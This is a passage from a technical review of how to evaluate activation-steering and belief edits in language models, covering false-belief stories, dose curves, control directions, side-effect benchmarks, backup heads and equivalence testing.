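*Language Models Might Not Understand You* (2025) shows one way to match stories with and without people. In its stories about people, a person moves to a third location without another character's knowledge. Some questions are about what that character believes, and others are about the events themselves. A third type is also about events, but in stories where an unnamed force moves objects around. The questions concern locations, but researchers could use the same design to ask about the order of events. The paper also suggests that models may give a person's last location simply because it is the most recent. An edit that weakened this tendency would improve false-belief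 scores without changing how the model represents beliefs.

Researchers could also look for a disturbance inside the model. *Temporal Context Reinstatement Drives Episodic-Like Order Memory in Long-Context Language Models* (2026) identified, in each model it studied, an attention head whose output contains a direction that encodes temporal order. To test whether the models use it, the researchers rescaled the part of the head's output o that lies along this direction ŵ and left the rest unchanged:

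o′ = o + (α − 1)(o·ŵ)ŵ

Setting α = 1 changes nothing, and setting α = 0 removes the temporal part. Random directions served as controls. In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, only one head was necessary for high accuracy on the ordering task, and it was also the model's top retrieval head. This is a reason for concern about belief edits, because the belief direction that Sahin and colleagues tested works partly through heads that retrieve a location. One could test this by running a belief edit and measuring how much o·ŵ changes in the temporal head.

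In the 70-billion-parameter version, the researchers tested 180 heads and found that removing the temporal directions of the others improved accuracy. An edit can therefore affect how a model handles time order without making it worse, and checking only for lower scores would miss this.

### Choosing between endings

The simplest test of continuation gives the model two endings and checks which one it considers more likely. For an ending with T tokens e_1, ..., e_T, the score is the average log probability:

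s = (1/T) Σ_t log P(e_t | story, earlier tokens of the ending)

Dividing by T keeps a short ending from winning merely because it is short. The endings in each pair should differ in one respect only:

| Pair of endings | If only Sally's belief changes |
|---|---|
| Sally looked in the basket / Sally looked in the box | the preference moves to the box |
| Sally opened the box and it was empty / and the marble was inside | "empty" stays ahead |
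| Anne came in from the garden / Anne came in from the kitchen | "garden" stays ahead |

The second pair is the most useful because Sally looks in the box in both endings and only the state of the world differs. As with short answers, the baseline is a control edit.

This test takes little compute and needs no judge. But the researcher supplies both endings, so the model never has to write a coherent one. A badly damaged model might still rank the endings correctly even if its own continuations are nonsense.

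### The likelihood of the original text

A second measure is how much the edit lowers the probability of the story's original next sentence. The probability should stay about the same for "Anne came in from the garden" but fall for "Sally took the marble out of the basket", because Sally now expects to find the marble elsewhere. Averaging over both kinds of sentence would mix damage with the intended effect.

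Measuring similarity to the original ending has the same problem. *Retell, Reward, Repeat* (2026) trained models to rewrite endings after a change in the story. In one item, Kimmy has landed in Paris for a class trip, and in the original ending she shops, sees the sights and feels excited. In the changed version, her plane crashed and killed everyone on board. One fine-tuned model repeated the original ending. That ending would get a perfect score for similarity, but it received 1 on four of five criteria. A crowd worker's ending, in which Kimmy's parents plan her funeral, received 3 on four criteria and 5 on the fifth.

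Researchers can also reverse the measure and use the unedited model to score what the edited one writes. *Is This Just Fantasy?* (2025) steered models towards improbable, impossible or inconceivable events as they continued 30 sentence openings, then measured the surprisal (negative log probability) of the first five generated tokens under the unsteered model. High surprisal counted as success because the aim was to produce unlikely events. But unreadable text also has high surprisal, so this measure alone cannot distinguish it from a readable account of an unlikely event.

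The unedited model would assign a low probability even to the continuation that a belief edit is meant to produce, in which Sally opens the box, because the story says she watched the move. One remedy is, again, to state in the text that Sally has forgotten the move. The intended continuation should then no longer get a low probability, while the timeline error and the nonsense still should. The score also has to cover more than the first few words, since three of the four continuations above start the same way.

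### Counting contradictions in free continuations

Only free continuation tests whether the model can keep the story consistent on its own. Researchers could adapt the scoring guide in *Shared Worlds, Private Minds* (2026), a paper about long-form writing. A model judge reads the writing prompt, the start of the story and the continuation, and gives whole-number scores from 0 (failure) to 4 (no meaningful weakness). It scores continuity with the start of the story separately from plot, creativity, development and language. Continuity covers events, characters, perspective and facts. The judge must cite evidence from the text for its scores.

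For a belief edit, checking the text against a list of settled facts would be more precise than giving it a general score. Before running the edit, the researcher writes down that the marble is in the basket, that Anne is in the garden, and that Sally's action came before Anne's. Raters who don't know which edit produced a text then mark each contradiction as an error about an object, a person or the order of events. Object errors deserve particular attention because Tsvilodub and colleagues found that removing theory-of-mind units impaired entity tracking. Longer texts have more room for contradictions, so errors should be counted per hundred words or in texts of a fixed length.

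Later events in a story can change an established fact without contradicting it. If Anne returns and puts the marble in her pocket, the marble is no longer in the basket, but the story is still consistent. Automatic checks for "marble" and "basket" in the same sentence would therefore work poorly.

An edit may also control one part of a longer output and leave the rest unchanged or make it worse. In Sun and Kazakov's tool-use experiment, the model had to fill in several fields. With the edit, it made the intended selection in 119 of 128 cases, but the complete output was right in only 68. The edit did not cause all of these mistakes, since the unedited model had also filled in other fields wrongly. Compared with that model, one field that did not depend on the edit became correct in seven cases and incorrect in twelve. Similarly, in the marble story, Sally might walk to the box but show no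 surprise when it is empty, and we would miss this if we scored only her first action.

### Repetition and fluency

Steering that is too strong often makes a model repeat itself. A simple measure compares the number of different pairs of neighbouring words with the number of all such pairs:

repetition = 1 − (different pairs / all pairs)

The incoherent continuation above has 15 pairs, of which 6 are distinct, so its repetition is 60%. The other three continuations, including the one with the timeline error, have 0%. The measure detects text that collapses into repetition, but not mistakes about the story.

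Fluency is usually a matter of perplexity, and the results depend heavily on the dose and on how the researchers found the direction. *Asymmetries in Spontaneous and Instructed Deception* (2026) steered a model away from deception and measured its perplexity on Wikipedia text. Some directions came from the last token of the prompt and others from the tokens of the response. For directions based on fabrication under instruction, perplexity was as follows:

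| Source of the direction | Strength −0.5 | Strength −1 | Strength −1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Last token of the prompt | 5.23 | 7.28 | 13.85 |
| Tokens of the response | 7.99 | 48.17 | 276 |

Random vectors left perplexity close to normal. The directions from the response raised it far more, yet they also steered the model less effectively, so higher perplexity doesn't show that an edit has reached its target. Random vectors would also be too mild a control here, as they were in Sahin and colleagues' experiment at layer 41.

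The values in the second row rise so steeply because perplexity is the exponential of cross-entropy. *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) uses cross-entropy instead because it is easier to interpret as the dose increases. On that scale, the second row becomes 2.08, 3.87 and 5.62, rising by nearly the same amount at each step.

These figures describe how well a steered model predicts text that someone else wrote, and do not describe the text it writes itself. Perplexity on the model's own text has a different weakness. A loop such as "was in the box was in the box" is easy to predict after the first few repetitions, so perplexity can be low even when the repetition measure detects a failure.

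### Judged coherence

Word-level measures and human judgments of coherence can give different results. *Latent Structure of Affective Representations in Large Language Models* (2026) compared steering a model directly towards negative emotion with steering it through a neutral state first. The indirect route raised the share of recognisable English words from 46% to 53%, but human ratings of coherence did not improve (2.47 for the direct route and 2.40 for the indirect one).

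Most large evaluations use a language model as the judge instead, because people are slow and expensive. *How Controllable Are Large Language Models?* (2026) lists its use of a model judge among its limitations. A model's scores can differ from people's, as they did for Li and colleagues' persuasion dialogues. Model judges can also favour longer texts or the first of two texts they are given. A three-point scale is too coarse to register a single error, such as a marble in the wrong place, in an otherwise fluent paragraph. A judge given the continuation without the story cannot detect contradictions between them.

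Comparing two texts may be more reliable than scoring each one. *Learning to Reason for Long-Form Story Generation* (2025) asked people who work in creative writing to choose between pairs of continuations, separately for qualities such as creativity, language and believable characters. *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* also compared pairs, to check that its ranking of steering strengths did not depend on the scoring scale. But the same model judged the pairs and gave the scores, so both methods would miss any problem that model cannot detect.

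Studies of belief edits also need to test the judge that checks the continuations for errors. Researchers could take good continuations from the unedited model, insert timeline errors and misplaced objects by hand, and count how many the judge finds. If it misses half of them, then finding no errors in the edited model's continuations would not show that the edit caused none.

### Separate scores for concept, relevance and fluency

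The best-known evaluation of steered text is a benchmark by Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025), in *AxBench*. They tested 500 concepts, such as the Golden Gate Bridge, in two versions of Google's Gemma 2 model. For each concept, they gave the steered model ten ordinary instructions, let it write up to 128 tokens, and tried 14 doses. A model judge then gave each response 0, 1 or 2 points for each of three qualities:

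- Concept (C): does the concept appear in the response?
- Instruction (I): does the response relate to the instruction?
- Fluency (F): is it fluent?

The overall score is the harmonic mean, 3 / (1/C + 1/I + 1/F), or zero if any of the three is zero. A fluent, relevant response that lacks the concept therefore scores zero, as does an unreadable response full of it. For belief edits, the score would not distinguish an edit that had no effect from one that had the intended effect but made the text unreadable.

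The researchers picked the best dose on half of the instructions and tested it on the other half. These are the average overall scores, out of 2:

| Method | Overall score |
|---|---|
| Describing the concept in the prompt | 0.894 |
| ReFT-r1, a direction trained to detect the concept and steer towards it | 0.543 |
| Mean difference | 0.239 |
| Sparse autoencoder feature | 0.165 |
| Linear probe | 0.098 |

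A sparse autoencoder is a network that breaks activations down into many directions, called features, each of which ideally stands for one concept. *Steering LLMs?* (Jørgensen and Hansen, 2026) showed that features score much higher on this benchmark when a supervised method selects and labels them, so part of the low score came from choosing the wrong features.

Mean differences and linear probes are also the usual sources of belief directions, but their low scores in *AxBench* do not apply directly to belief edits. *AxBench* asks a model to bring a topic into its answer to an unrelated instruction, so adding the topic makes the instruction harder to follow. Steering a model to write that Sally looks in the box does not require it to change the subject. The finding about steering strength is more likely to apply. As strength increased, the instruction score fell for every method. In earlier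 layers, the concept score rose at first and then fell, so beyond some point stronger edits had less of the intended effect as well as more side effects.

Yang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Does Steering Break Your Model?*, extended this comparison to 23 methods and 15 measures, including knowledge, mathematics and bias. They also tested whether effects found in English hold for prompts in Chinese, Korean, Italian and Spanish. These are the changes for three methods on the smaller Gemma model, again on scales from 0 to 2:

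| Method and language | Gain in concept | Loss of relevance | Loss of fluency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt, English | 0.96 | 0.11 | 0.01 |
| Prompt, other languages | 1.03 | 0.20 | 0.02 |
| A-PSR (trained directions in all layers), English | 1.31 | 0.48 | 0.07 |
| A-PSR, other languages | 1.34 | 0.58 | 0.05 |
| Mean difference, English | 0.31 | 0.27 | 0.26 |
| Mean difference, other languages | 0.31 | 0.61 | 0.58 |

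Steering with the mean difference lowered relevance and fluency each by nearly as much as it raised the concept score. In the other languages, the intended effect was the same, but relevance and fluency fell more than twice as much. Goyal and Daumé (2026), in *Steering Safely or Off a Cliff?*, likewise found that edits can pass ordinary specificity checks but fail when conditions change.

No activation-steering method had a stronger effect than prompting without also having larger side effects overall. A weak edit sometimes improved other scores, and reversing its direction removed or reversed the improvement. Yang and colleagues take this as a sign that the concepts overlap, since the effects of a general disturbance should not depend on the edit's direction. Running a belief edit in both directions would be an easy way to distinguish overlap from general disturbance.

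### Incoherent text and wrong answers

Two other studies found large losses of coherence. One of them, *What Can We Actually Steer?* (2025), covered 50 behaviours, from personality traits to imitations of public figures. Average coherence was 49.3 with steering and about 88 with prompting. Relevance was 44.0 with steering, compared with 78.6 and 82.4 for two kinds of prompt.

Sprejer, Stanchi and colleagues (2026), in *Mind the Performance Gap*, also checked whether the steered text led to the right answer. They used Auto Steer, a tool from the company Goodfire that selects features automatically, to steer two Llama models towards 14 behaviours, such as being funnier, more empathetic or more concise. The models then reasoned through 171 MMLU questions, and GPT-4o-mini scored the text's coherence from 1 to 5.

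| Model | Method | Behaviour | Coherence | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-8B | none | 2.8 | 4.6 | 64.1% |
| Llama-8B | prompt | 3.0 | 4.6 | 66.2% |
| Llama-8B | steering | 3.3 | 2.2 | 46.3% |
| Llama-70B | none | 3.1 | 4.9 | 85.5% |
| Llama-70B | prompt | 3.1 | 4.9 | 86.9% |
| Llama-70B | steering | 3.6 | 3.9 | 73.4% |

Asking for the same behaviours in the prompt did not lower accuracy, so the behaviours themselves did not cause the loss. Some of the loss may come from formatting, because responses without a properly marked answer counted as wrong. The experiment also lacked a random edit of equal size for comparison.

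Coherence and accuracy correlated at only about 0.3 across individual responses. Incoherent responses were more likely to be wrong, but coherence was a poor guide to whether any single answer was right. A coherent story continuation could also have the marble in the wrong place, so neither score can replace the other.

### Side effects at tolerable doses

Lower steering strengths avoid much of this damage. Anthropic's *Evaluating feature steering* (2024) steered an older model, Claude 3 Sonnet, with 29 features related to social bias and politics, at strengths from −20 to 20. For all 29 features, accuracy on MMLU changed little between −5 and 5 and dropped sharply outside that range. These values depend on how Anthropic scales features, so we can't infer from them whether a strength of 4 or 5 is safe for a belief direction.

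Even inside this range, steering had effects on neighbouring topics:

| Feature, moved from −5 to 5 | Intended or related effect | Off-target effect |
|---|---|---|
| Gender bias awareness | gender bias score rose by 10% | age bias score rose by 13% |
| Opposition to abortion | anti-abortion answers rose by 50% | anti-immigration answers rose by 21.6% |

The feature for immigration itself changed the anti-immigration answers by only 3.9%. Anthropic labelled the features by the texts that activate them, and concluded that these labels do not reliably predict the effects of steering. The same caution applies to belief directions. All the scores came from multiple-choice questions, so they are weak evidence of how steering affects the quality of longer texts.

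Siu, Crispino and colleagues (2025), in *SteeringSafety*, studied such shifts more systematically. They steered three models with five methods to reduce refusals, false statements or bias, and measured the effects on 18 datasets. Their score for side effects, which they call entanglement, is

entanglement = √[(1/n) Σ (score with steering − score without steering)²]

The sum runs over the n datasets outside the target. Squaring keeps gains and losses from cancelling, so an unintended improvement also counts as a side effect. The formula does not subtract the effect of a control edit.

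The side effects of steering varied widely. Reasoning scores changed by less than 2%, and steering also had little effect on tests with long documents. But it often changed social behaviours, such as agreeing with users too readily, and in the worst case the score for one such behaviour fell by 76%. Steering against false statements moved political answers by up to 25% to the right in one case and 28% to the left in another.

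The researchers also discarded any steering setting that changed the model's next-token probabilities on ordinary instructions by a KL divergence of more than 0.1 on average. Without this filter, steering was often more effective, but entanglement frequently more than doubled. Researchers studying belief representations could apply a similar filter using continuations of stories in which nobody has a false belief. Ordinary instructions, or the facts, sums and code on which Sahin and colleagues tested the stability of their edit, would be a weaker filter for them.

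Steering a model towards one concept can also shift related concepts as it reads a story. *Stories in Space* (2026) tracked how strongly a model associated each sentence with concepts such as happiness and anger. Steering towards sadness also changed its ratings for anger. These are the model's own ratings of the story rather than beliefs it attributes to a character, but a belief edit could plausibly affect related mental states in the same way. Sally might become forgetful or suspicious in the continuation, which a check for contradictions would not detect.

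A change in the intended score can be misleading. *The Necessity for Intervention Fidelity* compared the effects of steering away from social stereotypes in models with and without fine-tuning. Steering suppressed stereotypical outputs in models that had only been pretrained, as intended, but in fine-tuned models it mainly suppressed unrelated outputs. The combined scores hid this difference. The researchers suspect that fine-tuning makes activations point in more similar directions, so that an edit to one behaviour affects others. For a belief edit, the equivalent precaution is to report how often Sally looks in the box, in the basket and anywhere else, instead of a single score for how much the edit shifted her choice towards the box.

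## What side effects and clean results can each show

A belief edit may or may not also change answers about objects or the order of events, but neither result directly shows whether the edited direction is specific to belief. An edit to a representation that serves only belief can have side effects, and an edit to a more general one can appear to have none.

### Doses outside the normal range

Suppose a model has a direction that encodes only what Sally believes. If a researcher moves an activation ten times further along that direction than any story does, later layers receive a vector unlike any they processed in training. The model may then get the order of events wrong for reasons unrelated to Sally's belief.

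Even moderate edits can push activations outside their normal range, as Grant, Han and colleagues (2025) show in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*. Suppose the natural activations fill a disc of radius 1 around the origin, with (1, 0) and (0, 1) on its edge. Patching the first entry of (1, 0) into (0, 1) gives (1, 1), which is outside the disc, 1.41 from the centre, although each entry is a normal value by itself. Grant and colleagues also found such shifts in real models, including when they patched along a mean difference. A patch that replaces only part of an activation can therefore produce an unnatural one, even if the copied values come from a real run.

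An unnatural activation is harmless if its difference from natural ones doesn't affect later layers, but it is a problem if it triggers a computation that the model doesn't normally use. Some of the shift away from natural activations is also avoidable. Grant and colleagues trained a subspace with a penalty for unnatural activations, which reduced the shift without making the intervention less accurate.

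The effect of an edit may not grow steadily with its strength. Taimeskhanov, Vaiter and Garreau (2026), in *Towards Understanding Steering Strength*, analysed a simplified model in which steering with strength α adds αm_w to the logit of each token w, where m_w is a fixed number. The token's probability then changes at the rate

d log P(w) / dα = m_w − Σ_u P(u) m_u

A token becomes more likely only while its m_w is above the current average. As α grows, the tokens with the highest m_w gain probability and raise that average, so the probabilities of most other tokens rise, peak and fall. Experiments on eleven language models supported these predictions. The probability of "box" could therefore fall at a high α even if the edit has damaged nothing.

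Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues (2026), in *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering*, steered models towards personas. They found that when there are two possible answers, steering shifts the log odds of an answer, so its probability follows an S-shaped curve as the steering gets stronger. Near the middle of the curve, a slightly stronger edit can switch the answer.

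An unspecific edit can look specific when the model's original answer has a larger lead on some questions than on others. Suppose each unit of dose reduces this lead by 1 logit on both belief and location questions, and the lead starts at 2 logits on the belief question and 6 on the location question. A dose of 4 changes only the belief answer, even though the edit acts equally on both questions. A dose of 8 changes both answers.

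Strong edits can also make the output incoherent. In *Activation Steering Induces Emergent Misalignment* (2026), the number of coherent responses from Qwen3.5-27B fell from all 313 at a strength of 1 to 63 at a strength of 3 and 4 at a strength of 5. In *Behavioral Steering in a 35B MoE Language Model via SAE-Decoded Probe Vectors* (2026), intermediate doses of one edit made an agent perform worse, while higher doses led to a new, stable pattern of behaviour. This is an exception to the assumption in *Why Steering Works* (2026) that a model's abilities decline steadily as steering moves activations away from their natural range.

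The first test is therefore to vary the strength of the edit and plot a dose curve for each family of questions. If the side effects disappear at a strength that still changes the belief answers, the higher strength probably caused them. If they appear together with the changed belief answers even at low strengths, this explanation is much weaker. There may also be no strength that changes the belief answers without side effects. In *Narrative Lookahead in LLMs*, Jung, Kim and colleagues (2026) steered OLMo-3.1-32B as it wrote stories, to change the share of events that affected relationships between characters. Of the six strengths they tried, only the two highest shifted that share in both intended directions, and they somewhat reduced the quality of the text.

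Matched stories provide a natural scale for the dose. Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, call an activation's own value +1, the value from the matched text −1, and the midpoint between them 0. In their experiments on true and false statements, effects changed almost linearly from +1 to −1 and levelled off beyond −1. For Noor, +1 would be the value from the story being edited and −1 the value from her other story. Side effects of edits within this range are more informative than side effects of edits beyond it.

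Researchers can also change how they make the edit to see whether a side effect persists. *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior* (2026) used questions such as "What is four days after Monday?" Steering in a straight line produced unnatural outputs, while steering along the curve that natural activations follow changed the answer smoothly and in order. *Learning a Generative Meta-Model of LLM Activations* (2026) trained a network to return steered activations to their natural range, which made the text more fluent at the same concept strength. In *The Information Geometry of Softmax* (2026), an alternative to adding a vector changed unrelated outputs less. If a belief edit's side effect disappears with such a method and the intended effect remains, the original editing method caused the side effect.

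### Directions that mix belief with something else

A control edit of equal size can rule out general disturbance as the cause of an effect and show that the edit's direction matters. In Srivastav (2026), *Steering the Language Axis*, steering a small Qwen model from English towards Chinese made 99.4% of the characters in its output Chinese, compared with 2.7% for a random direction of the same length.

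Random directions are a lenient control, though. In a space with thousands of dimensions, they are nearly orthogonal to almost everything the model uses, so an edit of the same length may disturb the output much less. Luo, Liang and Xuan (2026), in *SteerCheck*, therefore matched edits by how much they changed next-token probabilities on unrelated prompts, measured as KL divergence. They steered Qwen3-14B away from agreeing too readily with users, which shifted the logits by 4.23 on average, and compared this with 320 directions of each of three kinds:

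| Control direction | 95th percentile of the effect | Controls with a larger effect than the real edit | Spread of cosines with the real direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 2.35 | 0 | 0.01 |
| Random, within the eight main dimensions of variation | 3.84 | 0 | 0.34 |
| Computed after randomly swapping the labels within pairs | 4.12 | 4 | 0.58 |

The cosine is 1 if two directions are the same and 0 if they are orthogonal. A quarter of the directions with swapped labels had a cosine above 0.5 with the real direction, and the four that outperformed it all had cosines above 0.8. A swapped-label control can therefore contain much of the direction it is meant to test.

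In the layer-41 experiment of Sahin and colleagues, a direction with shuffled labels did about half as much damage as the belief direction. If the shuffled direction happened to point partly the same way as the belief direction, the on-target effect was larger than the comparison suggests. Reporting the cosine between the two directions, and using many shuffled directions instead of one, would settle whether it did.

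No control of this kind can detect a mixture. A direction that encodes both Sally's belief and the first-mentioned location will beat random directions on both kinds of question. To separate the two, researchers can estimate a unit vector e for the suspected extra feature, preferably from stories without people, and remove it from the belief direction d:

d′ = d − (d·e)e

If steering with d′ still changes the belief answers but not the location answers, the side effect came from the mixture. If both effects disappear, either belief and location share a representation or e also contained information about belief. Steering with e alone helps tell these two explanations apart, since it should not change belief answers in stories where location and belief differ.

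Measuring the angle between two directions can't replace these experiments. In *How Far Can You Steer?*, Raj (2026) steered models along the direction for one behaviour and measured another, 1,176 times. The cosine between the two directions correlated at only 0.29 with the effect on the second behaviour. When Raj ignored the signs and compared only sizes, the correlation was 0.04.

### Shared stages before and after the belief

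A model might have a separate representation of Sally's belief in its middle layers, but use the same retrieval heads to answer questions about her belief and about the sandwich. Ablating those heads would disturb both kinds of answer. This would show that both depend on the same heads, but not that both depend on the earlier representation.

Patching from natural runs can locate the separate part, if there is one. With Noor's stories, a researcher can patch activations from the false-belief run into the control run, one layer and token position at a time, and ask the model what Noor believes and what the pitcher contains. If a patch changes the first answer to "oat" but leaves the second at "almond", that layer and position may be part of a belief-specific stage. If every patch that changes one answer also changes the other, a separate stage becomes less likely.

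Side effects are good evidence that an edit is not belief-specific if they occur at natural doses, exceed those of matched controls and remain after researchers remove suspected extra features. This evidence applies only to that edit. To conclude that the model has no belief-specific representation, researchers would have to search widely and fail to find one.

### Control questions that miss the damage

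A clean result covers only the questions tested. Raj chose steering strengths that kept losses on three general benchmarks within a fixed limit. With a limit of 3 percentage points, the steered models still lost an average of 10.2 points on mathematical word problems, which were not among the three benchmarks. Their perplexity on Wikipedia text also rose by 6.6%. Similarly, a belief edit tuned to preserve answers about places could still damage answers about time.

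Control questions that closely resemble the belief questions can also be too easy. If the correct answer's logit is far above the others, an edit can shrink that lead without changing the model's answer. Researchers can choose control questions on which the unedited model is about as confident as it is on the belief questions, and report logits as well as answers. They should also show that the test can detect damage, for example by confirming that an edit known to disrupt object tracking lowers the score.

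An unchanged answer doesn't show that the model's information about objects is intact, because the answer may depend on another copy of that information. In *The Belief-Action Gap in Language Model Agents*, Okcu, Wang and colleagues (2026) studied a model that moved through a grid with a key and a locked door. Before the model began to reason, a probe could detect with 100% accuracy whether the model had the key and whether the door was open. But editing highly decodable information of this kind during the reasoning gave the researchers only limited control over the model's next move. Replacing its reasoning text had a much stronger effect.

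### Backup components

Backup components can also hide the effect of an ablation. In *The Hydra Effect* (2023), McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues ablated one attention layer and found that another compensated. *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (2024) found self-repair in models of several families and sizes, though it was incomplete.

The best-studied case concerns GPT-2 small and sentences such as "Mary and John went to the store; John gave a drink to". Three attention heads normally help the model write "Mary". *Conditional Co-Ablation* (Gong, Lu and colleagues, 2026) reports that removing all three changes the 2.57-logit lead of "Mary" over "John" by only 0.28 logits, because eight backup heads compensate. Removing the backups as well does 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of the effects of removing each head alone.

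Retrieval heads, which also matter for tracking objects, have backups too. In *When Bigger Becomes Brittle* (2026), ablating ten of them in GPT-2 XL triggered 0.97 logits of repair, 0.51 of which came from other heads and MLP layers contributing more. So if someone removes a set of "belief units" and the model still tracks objects correctly, those units may have been part of object tracking anyway.

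To find backups, Gong and colleagues measure how much more a component matters once the original set S is gone:

growth of u = (effect of ablating u after removing S) − (effect of ablating u in the intact model)

A backup has a large growth score, while a component that never matters has a score near zero. When S was the three original heads, the score ranked a known backup above another head 94% of the time. When S was a different set of heads whose ablation did similar damage, it did so 40% of the time, slightly worse than chance. For belief units, the test would check whether answers about objects depend more on other heads after the units are ablated. One could also hold the suspected backups at their values from the intact model, so that the ablation can't change them.

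If backups prevent anyone from observing a loss, we can reasonably say that the edit had no side effect on the model's behaviour. But this doesn't show that the removed units serve only belief in the intact model, because they may also have other functions there that the backups take over after the edit.

Ahmad and colleagues dispute that backups switch on at all. They argue that some components always push against a signal, so that removing the signal also removes their opposition. On this account, a component's contribution to the answer is

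E(λ) = own + γλ

where λ is the dose on the scale above and γ is fixed. In their four main models, 68 of 81 components had a slope clearly different from zero, and 52 of those worked against the signal. Since compensation of this kind grows in proportion to the edit, a smaller dose would not avoid it. Measuring several doses would reveal it, though, whereas a single ablation can't distinguish a component that switches on from one that was active all along.

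### The dispute over subspace patching

A patch can also change the right answers through a route that the model doesn't normally use. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, illustrate this with a tiny network that copies its input x. It has three hidden units and computes its output y from them:

h = (x, 0, x), y = 0·h₁ + 2·h₂ + 1·h₃ = x

The first unit varies with the input but has no effect on the output, and the second is always zero, though it would affect the output if it were active. Patching a run with x = 1 from a run with x = 5, along the direction (1, 1, 0)/√2, changes the hidden units to (3, 2, 1). The output is then 2·2 + 1 = 5, the same as in the x = 5 run. The patch produces this output by using the variation in the first unit to activate the second, and it leaves the third unit, which normally carries the signal, unchanged.

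Makelov and colleagues then looked for the same thing in GPT-2 small. On the task with Mary and John, they trained directions to carry information about which name came first. The third column shows the share of the correct name's lead that each patch removed, so values above 100% mean the wrong name moved ahead on average.

| Location | What they patched | Lead removed | Answers changed |
|---|---|---|---|
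| MLP layer | everything | −8% | 0.0% |
| MLP layer | learned direction | 46.7% | 4.2% |
| MLP layer | only the part of it that later layers can read | 13.5% | 0.2% |
| Residual stream | everything | 123.6% | 54.8% |
| Residual stream | learned direction | 140.7% | 74.8% |
| Residual stream | only the part of it that later layers can read | 127.5% | 63.1% |

Patching the learned direction in the MLP layer had a considerable effect, though patching the whole layer had no such effect. Removing the part of the direction that later layers can't read also eliminated most of the effect. Makelov and colleagues call this an interpretability illusion, but they regard the direction in the residual stream as a real representation.

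Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), who had developed the method for learning such directions, objected in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*. They applied the test for illusions to the third unit of the tiny network, which carries the signal. Keeping only the part of that direction that affects the output leaves 20% of the patch's effect, so the test would wrongly reject it. They also consider a direction that changes 4.2% of the answers to be the result of a failed search rather than a misleading success. Makelov and colleagues defend measuring the reduction in the lead instead. They argue that several components often share a signal, so one that removes half of the lead matters even if few answers change.

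The two sides largely agree on the measurements but disagree on what to conclude from them. In *Whose Effect Is It?*, Tanyel and Ayvaz (2026) offer a simpler check that avoids the disputed test. They compare the effect of patching the learned part with the effect of patching the whole activation at the same place. The effects of an activation's orthogonal parts approximately add up to the effect of the whole. In the MLP layer above, the rest of the activation must therefore have had an effect of about −55%, which cancelled the 46.7% from the learned direction. Even in the residual stream, the learned direction's effect exceeded that of the whole activation by 17 points.

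Tanyel and Ayvaz trace most of this excess to training that rewards ever larger effects. When they trained directions to match a target effect instead, most of the excess disappeared. Mean differences and linear probes don't involve such training, so this concern applies mainly to learned belief subspaces.

A clean result can be seriously misleading when the edit was trained to produce it. Suppose researchers train a subspace to change the model's answer about Noor's belief but not its answer about the pitcher. If patching the whole activation at the same location barely changes the belief answer, the model probably doesn't rely on that location for Noor's belief. The edit might still be a precise way to control the model, but it would not show how the model represents beliefs.

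### When a difference is not significant

Researchers often report that an edit had "no significant effect" on control questions, but this result can mean little. In the following invented example, each version of the model answers a separate set of 200 questions about the order of events.

| Outcome | Belief edit | Random direction | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Belief answers changed | 60% | 8% | +52 points |
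| Order of events correct | 84% | 88% | −4 points |

The on-target effect is large. For the order of events, the standard error of the difference is

√(0.84·0.16/200 + 0.88·0.12/200) ≈ 0.035

and the 95% interval is −4 ± 6.8 points, or −10.8 to +2.8. Since it includes zero, the loss is not statistically significant. But it also includes a loss of 10 points, which would be a serious side effect. These data support neither "the edit disturbs time order" nor "the edit leaves time order alone".

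In Raj's study, each steered model answered only 64 mathematical word problems, and in 42 of the 56 conditions the interval for the change included zero. Each of those 42 conditions, taken alone, showed no significant loss, although the average loss across all 56 was about 10 points.

Equivalence testing reverses the usual burden of proof by requiring evidence that the difference is negligible. The researchers first choose a margin, the largest difference they consider negligible, for example 3 points. They conclude that the two edits are equivalent only if the whole 90% interval for the difference lies between −3 and +3. The interval is 90% because the method combines two one-sided tests at the 5% level, one to rule out a loss beyond the margin and one to rule out a gain beyond it. In the example, the 90% interval runs from −9.7 to +1.7, so the edit fails the test because the interval extends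 below −3.

The test needs many more questions than researchers usually ask. If both accuracies are 88%, the number per version at which the interval is just narrow enough is

n = 1.645² · 2 · 0.88 · 0.12 / 0.03² ≈ 635

Even then, it fits only if the observed difference is exactly zero. Each version needs about 2,000 questions for an 80% chance of passing when there is no true difference.

The test needs fewer questions if both versions answer the same ones. If the two runs differ in correctness on 6% of the questions, half in each direction, about 570 questions are enough for the same 80% chance. Testing several families makes the standard harder to meet. With four independent families, an edit with no side effects would pass all four only 41% of the time.

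Researchers have to fix the margin in advance, because almost any result looks negligible if they can choose the margin afterwards. Raj used limits of 1, 3 and 5 points, selected the edits on one set of questions and tested them unchanged on another. The share of edits that still worked and stayed within the limit was 38% at 1 point, 73% at 3 and 77% at 5. Raj notes that the 38% figure may partly reflect measurement uncertainty. These limits apply only to losses, but a test of specificity should also count unexpected gains.

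### The minimum report

A claim that an edit is specific to belief needs at least the following evidence:

1. A dose curve for every family of questions, in logits and in answers, with the range of values that occurs in natural stories marked on it. For ablations, this means several partial doses and a test for backups.
2. Control edits that disturb unrelated text as much as the belief edit does, including many random and shuffled directions and their cosines with the belief direction. For a learned subspace, a patch of the whole activation as well.
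3. Close control questions about the same story, such as the object's real location, its earlier location and the order of events, at a difficulty similar to that of the belief questions. Distant ones, such as grammar and general knowledge, can then reveal broader damage.
4. A margin for each control family, fixed before the test, and enough new questions to show that the difference lies within it.
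5. A reverse case, in which another edit impairs the control answers by more than the margin but leaves the belief answers within theirs. Without it, the belief questions might simply be easier to disrupt.
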